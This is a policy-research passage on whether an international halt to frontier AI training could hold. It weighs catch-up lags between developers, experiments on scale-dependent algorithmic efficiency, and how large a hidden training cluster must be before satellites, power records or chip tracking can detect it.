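| DeepSeek V4-Flash | April 2026 | 2.5 × 10^24 | $2.5 million | no score |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | $10 million | no score |
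| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | $66 million | 150 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a tenth of the computation. Epoch labels its figure for GPT-5's computation speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. The costs cover only the training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments, so a new company could not expect to reach this level for $6 million.

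Followers' models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

These training runs were cheap by industry standards, but all of them would exceed MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek V4-Pro would fall just below a cap of 10^25. The level of the cap therefore affects how quickly law-abiding developers could catch up. If the computation needed falls sixfold a year, a developer under MIRI's cap would have to wait about 15 months to match V4-Pro, instead of about two years at MIRI's threefold rate. A developer under a cap of 10^27 would not have to wait.

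Comparing other models' scores with GPT-5's shows how many companies can reach a recent frontier. By late May 2026, less than ten months after GPT-5's release, at least five other developers had a model that scored at least as high: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba. Z.ai was less than a tenth of a point short. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact order means little, but the number of developers at that level had clearly grown from one to about seven.

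All seven are well-funded companies, not university groups or small startups. Still, catching up does not require a large share of the world's hardware. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where four of the leading open-weight developers are based.

### If the leader stopped

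The published lags measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. Under a halt, the time followers need to reach the leaders' current level would matter more, and that can be longer than the published lag if the gap has been growing.

scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview by extending past trends. Chinese developers as a group would reach its level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. Moonshot and Z.ai, the two fastest-improving Chinese developers, would each need just under nine months on their own trends. A rougher calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch's gap was 8 points, and scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai were improving by 14 and 16 points a year, so either could cover the distance in six or seven months. If the gap were 11 points, the top of Epoch's range, Moonshot would need nearly ten.

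Followers would therefore probably match a frozen frontier within about a year, if the rules let them train models as large as they do now. This supports the skeptics' claim that a halt would bring more actors to the cap. Unreleased models could add a few months to the estimate, and a low compute cap could add more.

These data come from a race, in which followers can copy what the leaders publish and sometimes train on their models' outputs. Gan's model suggests that followers would slow down if they had less to copy, but a halt would not remove all of this help. If the owner of the frozen frontier model kept selling access to it, followers could keep learning from it until they matched it.

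The record on overtaking is harder to interpret. None of the open-weight models on Raschka's list matched the closed frontier at release. Google has far more hardware than the Chinese developers, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly led Epoch's index in February 2026. Google later fell behind, but by October it was back within three points of the top. This fits the defenders' view that exceeding the frontier takes much more hardware than reaching it.

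But the leaders kept improving while followers were catching up. Kimi K2.6 outscored GPT-5 in April 2026, so if OpenAI had stopped at GPT-5 and everyone else had carried on, Moonshot would now count as having overtaken it. Followers can also lead on particular skills. When Kimi K3 came out, it beat every other model, including Claude Fable 5, on a test of web page design. In scaling01's projections, Chinese models overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch's index.

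By the time Moonshot passed GPT-5, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released stronger models that Moonshot could learn from. Nobody has observed a follower reach the frontier and then have to continue with no one ahead of it and a limit on the size of its training runs.

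## Experiments on whether efficiency gains continue without larger training runs

Most estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. If so, methods could keep improving long after a halt had ended large runs. In the extreme case that Barnett describes, a single consumer graphics chip would be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, and limits on computation would no longer work. But if the biggest savings appear only in large runs, a halt would also stop much of the improvement in methods that could undermine it.

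*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training small language models with old and new methods. An earlier study had estimated that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tried to find the sources of that gain.

### Removing improvements one at a time

They began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one part of a modern model at a time with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. The model was a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters.

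The largest gain from any single change was 1.87-fold, which saves a little less than half the computation. It came from rescaling the signals inside the network before each layer's main step instead of after it. A newer rule for adjusting the parameters gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold.

The gains also overlapped. If the separate effects multiplied, reverting four parts at once to roughly their 2017 versions should have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but it reduced it by a factor of only 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse there than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit, so the test would overstate the modern engine's advance.

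Even replacing the networks of the early 2010s with a modern transformer cut the compute needed only 7.9-fold at this scale. Adding other studies' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. That is nearly 300 times too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain.

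### Savings that grow with the size of the run

A scale-dependent improvement is a method whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Suppose method P halves the computation needed at every size. Method Q also halves it at 10^22 FLOP, but the reduction doubles with every hundredfold increase in computation, reaching 4-fold at 10^24 and 8-fold at 10^26. A developer limited to 10^22 FLOP gains equally from either method, while one with 10^26 gains four times as much from Q as from P.

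Suppose the leading companies adopt Q and then spend eight years increasing their training runs from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Their efficiency relative to the old method rises from 2-fold to 8-fold, or about 19% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. If the runs stop growing, this apparent progress stops too.

To look for such effects, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million and 20.5 million parameters respectively. LSTMs, the leading language networks before 2017, read text one word at a time and carry forward a limited memory, whereas a transformer can process all the words of a passage at once. With X as the training computation in FLOP, the fitted curves were

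transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × X^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × X^(−0.067)

The transformer's error falls faster as computation grows. Its advantage, measured by the computation needed to reach the same error, therefore grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's computation. The advantage was 7.9-fold in very small runs and 29-fold in somewhat larger ones, and is about 77-fold at the run sizes of 2017 according to the curves. The modern transformer and the version with four older parts had nearly the same exponent, so the refinements that replaced those parts save about the same proportion of computation at any size.

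The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide computation between a bigger model and more training text. Guidance from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, recommended spending most extra computation on a bigger model. In 2022, the paper introducing the Chinchilla model found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, following the newer advice saves a factor of 1.2 in computation at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. The calculation assumes that developers followed each rule in its time, which is unclear for many models.

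At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for training budgets in 2023, the estimated gains since the LSTM are:

| Change | Saving in computation | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All scale-invariant changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the total, which is within a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate. In a run of 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together might cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that a decade of better hardware would bring.

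Training budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period, so a method adopted once appeared to deliver new gains every year. The measured rate also depends on which models are used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

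The 88% share is more certain than the total. The experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total.

### Sorting methods by the computation they need

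In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) studied the same question by classifying well-known methods. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm in small runs but helps a lot in large ones. They used published results to estimate how much computation each method saves, then tested five of the methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. A value below 1 means the method made training less efficient.

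| Method | Class | Saving estimated from published work | Measured, 50 million parameters | Measured, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture of experts | dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
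| Layer normalization | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The three independent methods together | independent | no estimate | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a transformer that compares each word with the others. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons, multi-query attention saves memory mainly when the finished model runs, and FlashAttention saves time on the chip without reducing the number of operations.

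The published estimates are consistent with Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion that the largest gains need scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), one of the study's co-authors, estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

The experiments support this less clearly. Both compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, but by the study's measure neither overtook the baseline. The values reported for the two methods in the larger model look wrong, because both finished that test with a lower error than the baseline (3.418 for sparse attention and 3.535 for multi-query attention, against 3.542), which by the study's definition should give values of at least 1.

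The three compute-independent methods lost about half their combined benefit when the model doubled in size. If that pattern continued, they would most help small runs, which a halt would still allow. However, two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and training stopped after 50,000 steps because of cost, while a full run takes about 600,000.

Sanderson and colleagues also examine DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s to train. American export controls limited DeepSeek's access to better chips at the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on the more powerful H100 and performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving. They acknowledge that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and that its chief executive said the company's real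 problem was the chip bans, not money.

But DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence that progress would survive a halt. Josephson notes that the most important methods DeepSeek used were compute-dependent, so they worked well because the company could still train a very large model. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on V3, took about four times the computation that MIRI's treaty would allow. V3 therefore shows what a company can do with fewer and weaker chips than its rivals have, which is a much looser limit than MIRI's.

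### Discovering a method and benefiting from it

Researchers can discover a method with little computation even if it needs a large training run to show its full value. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* estimated how much computation the original researchers used in their published experiments on 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the training computation of GPT-2, a 2019 model, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. A quarter took almost no computation, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers can check them without training a whole model.

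The transformer, the largest scale-dependent improvement on record, is on the list. Its inventors' experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, which one H100 at full speed could perform in about 11 hours. That is far below every proposed cap on computation, so only a ban on the research itself could have stopped the experiments. MIRI's treaty would add such a ban to its cap.

These figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that a method holds up at scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation to discover, the amount also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median such innovation in 2028 would need 10^24 FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and a low cap would start to obstruct the research itself.

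Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method whose benefits grow with scale can look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers who cannot run large ones might never notice it. In their own data, this seems to depend on the method. The transformer was already nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of about 10^15 FLOP, a difference that would be hard to miss. But anyone who tried sparse attention only on Sanderson and colleagues' smaller model would probably have abandoned it.

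Josephson reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that experiments leading labs now consider small can use dozens or hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. Both points may be right, in which case experiments of this size matter for a halt, because MIRI's treaty would monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents but would not ban all work on them. If inspectors approved experiments on a few hundred chips, researchers could keep finding methods that they were not allowed to use at full size.

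### Two models of progress under limited computation

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how progress depends on computation. Capability is Y, the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. It depends on training computation X and on the quality of methods A, which multiplies the effect of X:

Y = G(A × X)

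G is a function that turns effective computation into task length. Methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of computation E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find as methods improve. If E grows at a steady rate, methods eventually settle into steady growth too:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

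When training and experimental computation grow together, the growth rate of Y is proportional to theirs. Under the same equations, if both stopped growing, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β equal to 1, for example, methods that had been getting three times as good every year would instead improve by a fixed amount each year. After four years they would be 5.4 times as good, rather than 81 times.

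This version assumes that computation, not researchers' time, limits progress. The paper's appendix drops that assumption and uses estimates for OpenAI in which researchers' time has about two thirds of the weight and λ/β is 0.95. With these estimates, halving the growth of computation would cut the growth in task length by about 45% instead of 50%. If experimental computation stopped growing but staff numbers kept rising 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have, the equation implies that methods would eventually improve about 1.35-fold a year.

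The evidence for the model covers only part of it. In two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, task length rose with training computation in much the way the model predicts. This tests how capability depends on training computation when methods are fixed. The model also assumes that methods depend on experimental computation, and that assumption matters most for a halt.

A cap on the size of each run might not freeze E either. A company that owned 100,000 chips could obey a 10^24 limit and still run thousands of smaller experiments, so its methods might improve almost as fast as before. Under this model, a halt slows progress in methods only if it also limits research or the total supply of chips.

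Different estimates of progress at fixed computation lead to very different estimates of how long a halt could last. The table assumes, as in an earlier example, that exceeding the frontier takes 100 times as much computation as anyone could hide.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until a hidden run could exceed the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's figure | 3-fold | 4.2 |
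| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 5.0 |
| Forethought, fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 1.9-fold | 7.2 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
| OpenAI's staff grows, experimental computation does not | 1.35-fold | about 15 |

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2.5 and 1.5 in its summary of Gundlach and colleagues' findings. The 1.9 comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which used the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper. That version extrapolated to 2025 instead of 2023, according to MIT FutureTech's *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubles about every 7 months if computation grows along its historical path, and about every 13 months if computation is held constant.

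Even the slower historical rates could overstate progress during a halt, because they include the switch to transformers, which everyone has already made. The scale-invariant changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted improved efficiency 2.6-fold over about six years, or roughly 17% a year, but that figure leaves out improvements in data and post-training. Forethought concludes that if most improvements depend on scale, a cap on training runs would work better than its designers thought, and they would have less need to ban research.

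The appendix of Cunningham and colleagues' paper makes the same point with a simpler model. The usual assumption is that methods and computation multiply without limit:

capability = A × X

For an extreme case of scale dependence, they suggest

capability = min(A, X) × X

where min(A, X) is the smaller of the two. Better methods help only while A is below X. After that, capability stalls at X² until computation grows.

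Suppose X is 100. Raising A from 20 to 100 raises capability from 2,000 to 10,000 under either equation. Raising A again, to 1,000, raises capability to 100,000 under the usual equation but leaves it at 10,000 under the scale-dependent one. Under the scale-dependent equation, researchers at the cap would therefore be unable to raise capability further by improving their methods.

Strong scale dependence would make it harder to pass the frontier with a small run, but it would also increase the reward for a forbidden large one. Under the same equation, unused methods accumulate while X stays at 100. Someone who then broke the halt by doubling the computation to 200 would reach a capability of 40,000, four times the old limit. Under the usual equation, doubling the computation only doubles capability.

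### Reasons the pattern might not hold

All the experiments used tiny models. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about a billion times less computation than a run of 10^26 FLOP. The team also compared transformers, which the field has spent years learning to scale, with LSTMs, which received much less attention, so better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap. Evidence on mixture of experts, however, suggests that scale matters more than the original calculation allowed. Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grew with computation.

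The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues also ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers and has taught models to reason at length before they reply. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training computation would have, although these models cost more to run.

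Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale as well. A model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward its successes, and small models seem to stop improving sooner. Nobody has measured this properly. Dependence on scale would also give a halt only limited protection, because developers could download a large model that already succeeds often enough and train it further. MIRI's treaty would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on older models, and it is unclear how much that would improve them.

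Some improvements may help small training runs more than large ones. Forethought cites a study that found data filtering, the removal of low-quality text before training, helps when computation is scarce but becomes useless or harmful when there is enough computation. If much recent progress comes from better data, experiments on network design could understate what small developers have gained.

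Researchers' incentives would change too. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the field may have found methods that favor large runs because companies were building ever larger ones. Under a long limit on computation, researchers would have reason to seek methods that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* raises the same possibility and predicts that researchers short of computation would run smaller tests and abandon bad ideas sooner. Past data cannot show how much they would find, because the best-funded developers have never worked under such a limit.

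Forethought adds that forecasts based on the past could be too high or too low. It pictures each level of computation as making new improvements possible, which people then look for over the following years. On this view, the level of the cap also matters because a cap of 10^24 FLOP would confine researchers to a range that many groups have already searched, while a cap of 10^27 would leave them a newer range with more left to find.

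### A country with few chips

The hardest case for a halt is a country that refuses to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that such a country could keep researching methods and hardware and, in the extreme case, cancel out the member countries' advantage in computation. But it judges that this "would take many years of research by a compute-poor rogue state".

Part of the team's reasoning is that if the United States, China and their close allies all took part, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make the most advanced AI chips. Outsiders' existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, and the agreement would stop outsiders from renting more computing power abroad.

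The agreement would also slow research. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist banned research anywhere in the world. They would discourage experts from traveling to countries outside the agreement and pay former AI developers to do safer work, which would make them more expensive to recruit. The team admits that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so even a handful who moved could greatly help an outside program.

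The team gives no calculation to support "many years", and the time depends on how fast efficiency improves. A country with a hundredth of the computation needed to exceed the frontier would take two years to do so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, and about eleven if it improved 1.5-fold a year. The evidence on scale dependence makes the longer times more plausible, particularly for a country that can no longer copy a leader and has few chips for experiments. That evidence is much less reassuring about a country that already owns tens of thousands of chips when the halt begins. Such a country could run the mid-sized experiments that reveal scale-dependent methods, and would have the hardware to use what it found.

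## Detection studies: how large a forbidden training run must be to be seen

A country that hid tens of thousands of chips before a halt began would be much less dangerous if others could find them. Defenders of a halt think the chips could be found, because going beyond the frontier takes so much hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten tested part of that claim by asking how small a facility must be to escape the known detection methods.

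### What enforcers have to do

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement. Enforcers therefore have to stop the owners of inspected chips from using them for forbidden training, make sure every new chip goes to an inspected facility, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

For each task, the researchers looked for an enforcement breaking point, the facility size below which a method stops working. They found a clear one only for the search for undeclared chips. Once inspectors know where a chip is, they can watch it however low the cap is, and as a last resort they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from a handful of very large factories. But smaller undeclared clusters are harder to find, because they give off weaker signals and resemble more of the ordinary buildings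 around them.

People drafting proposals have focused on chips that inspectors already know about. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed, two (one by Al Ramiah and colleagues, the other by Aguirre) include no measure for finding undeclared chips.

### Why small data centers are hard to find

Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a data center is easiest to identify from above by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts (MW). Removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is suspicious, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

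At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like what hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use. At 100, ordinary air-conditioning units are enough, which 43% of American commercial buildings have. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but they don't help much when the outside of the building looks ordinary.

Electricity records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than by night, while a data center draws a steady load. A utility can see a steady 10 MW, although smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A steady 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, is typical of a mid-sized business with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations. The United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

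The number of sites to check also grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. An international inspectorate could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW but would struggle to visit every site above 0.1 MW. Even the larger count leaves out ordinary buildings that might contain undeclared chips.

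The main evidence that satellites can detect data centers as small as 10 MW comes from Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. It identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the detection limit could lie anywhere in that range, which corresponds to about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

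Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one. If a program wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, inspectors in a country with a million commercial buildings would have a thousand false leads.

### Tracing chips through their owners

Investigators can also use paperwork as evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with news and satellite images, then uses permits and company disclosures to estimate a site's power and computing capacity. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, this search located facilities containing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but Epoch traced 78% of the chips, or 15.7 million, to the companies that owned them.

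Of the other 4.5 million chips, Epoch attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is a hundred times the breaking point, but it doesn't mean that anyone has gathered so many chips in one place.

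Epoch's researchers warn in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that their map is incomplete and that many data centers below 100 MW may never appear in news reports or existing databases. A 100 MW data center is ten times the size at which Clymer's program worked. However, Epoch was looking for large sites using public information. Governments can also use spies, whistleblowers and sales records, and may have methods that outsiders don't know about.

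### Deliberate hiding

The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that it rests on a single analysis by an outside researcher. That analysis shows that facilities of this size can be detected, but it doesn't rule out detecting smaller ones.

They cannot rule out undetected facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding them, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe this range as highly uncertain.

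A secret training run may be easier to detect through the people involved than through its buildings. A large project needs many staff, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work, partly because governments could start them without new technology. But these methods work less well when few people know the secret, as in a small project, or when those who know it are loyal.

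### From chips to caps

To relate a number of chips to a compute cap, multiply the number of chips by their speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the length of the run. Chips in a training run spend some of their time waiting for data, so 40% of full speed is a reasonable assumption. For 10,000 H100-equivalents, this gives

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

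or about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day and 1.3 × 10^26 a year.

How that compares with the frontier depends on the size of the largest runs in 2026, which companies rarely disclose. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses a fairly low estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and calculates that such a run would take 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity, as much as Estonia uses in four days. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

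Other estimates are higher. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculates from Anthropic's total computing supply that Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. *My picture of the present in AI* calculates that running 200,000 H100s for three months at 40% of full speed would provide a similar amount, 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The table applies the same arithmetic to these estimates, the proposed caps and some earlier models. The figures for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4 come from Epoch AI, which labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative.

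| Training run or cap | FLOP | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap | 10^24 | 3 days | 80 |
| Ceiling mentioned by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 29 days | 790 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 61 days | 1,700 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 190 days | 5,200 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.2 years | 12,000 |
| 2026 frontier, low estimate | 3 × 10^26 | 2.4 years | 24,000 |
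| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 years | 40,000 |
| 2026 frontier, high estimate; Miotti's and Aguirre's caps | 10^27 | 7.9 years | 79,000 |

These times could be too long by a factor of two. The hardware calculation for 2026 assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a less precise number format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast.

Outside observation therefore detects violations of a high cap much better than violations of a low one. Reaching 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about eight times the smallest number of chips that satellites can reliably detect. Reaching MIRI's cap in a year would take about 80 chips, less than a hundredth of that minimum, and no satellite or electricity meter is likely to reveal so few.

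Still, a training run can break a low cap without exceeding the frontier. A secret run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would be several hundred times smaller than the largest runs of 2026, so inspectors could miss it without allowing anyone to build a more capable model than already exists.

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, 10,000 hidden chips would take about two years to threaten a frontier of 10^27 FLOP. With 100,000 chips, the owner could match that frontier in about 290 days without any better methods. Whether a halt is secure at the start can therefore depend on how many chips someone could deliberately hide, which is uncertain by a factor of ten.

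### Whether the final run is the right measure

The best model doesn't always come from the largest run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) finds that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 set a new state of the art when it came out. GPT-5's training took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about an eighth of the estimate for Grok 4. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the run could have been done in a little over six months.

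OpenAI did this by putting more effort into post-training, using the new reasoning techniques. In Epoch's illustration, a developer who would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

Epoch expected the saving to be temporary. Post-training began as a tiny share of total training compute, so companies could expand it without adding much to the total, but at the rate it was growing it would soon use as much compute as the rest of training. The higher estimates for 2026 fit that prediction. Even so, GPT-5 shows that a new kind of training can move the frontier without a record-sized run, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on size alone to detect violations.

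The final run, however, uses only part of the computation needed to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. If a secret 10^27 FLOP run needed the same proportion of other work, the total would be 10^28 FLOP, which would take nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents running for a year.

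That figure is probably too high for a hidden project. It comes from one company in one year, and Epoch notes that a competitor who learns what worked for the leader can avoid much of the cost. Someone trying to pass a halted frontier would have nobody ahead to copy, but could still use results from small, legal experiments elsewhere. The true requirement is probably between one and ten times the final run.

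### Better chips behind the same signal

Satellites can detect a data center's heat but not how much computation it performs, so as chips improve, a data center of a given size can do more training without looking any different from above. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the capacity of a facility drawing 10 MW would grow from the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s to about 100,000 in five years.

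Computing capacity per megawatt varies greatly among recent data centers. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a site with 20,000 H100-equivalents whose computing equipment needs only 16 MW. The site is still easy to recognize because one unfinished building already has 17 cooling units on its roof. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a larger site holds 199,000 H100-equivalents at 237 MW, and projects 904,000 at 395 MW in 2028. That would be an increase from about 840 to 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

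The improvement helps a hidden developer only if new chips keep arriving, so control over new chips keeps outside observation useful for longer.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Chip tracking means recording each AI chip when the factory makes it, then following it through testing and packaging until workers install it in an inspected data center. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, governments would normally refuse to let chips or chip-making equipment leave the tracking system, and would stop production at any factory they could not track.

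Tracking chips is feasible because so few companies can make the parts. Besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, frontier chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative at a similar scale. If tracking failed, governments could in principle stop all production at these few sites.

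A secret factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to be practical today. It might become practical if the computation needed for a dangerous model fell far enough for less advanced chips to suffice. Even then, the factory would be larger than the cluster that used its chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to lose the ability to find hidden clusters before they lose the ability to find hidden factories.

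Tracking new chips does nothing about the millions that already exist, and the analysis doesn't cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors. A violator that needs fewer chips can also divert them in transit more easily. The lower the cap, therefore, the fewer chips can go missing before a violator has enough to exceed it.

Existing trade controls have fallen far short of that standard. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The gap is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion of chips into China, enough for about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Lake Mariner's cost of roughly $30,000 each. The proposed tracking would be much stricter than those controls, which did not follow every chip to its destination. But the scale of the apparent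 smuggling shows how strong the incentive to evade the tracking would be.

Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that spreading a run across many sites could weaken rules based on cluster size. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) concludes that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather enough computing power to match the frontier this decade.

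### Inspecting the sites everyone knows about

A data center that is easy to see can still be used to break the rules. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that it could complete that many in a month. Together they would use over 4 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the lower caps. According to 404 Media, Epoch's researchers told readers of their data-center map that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who is using it or how much.

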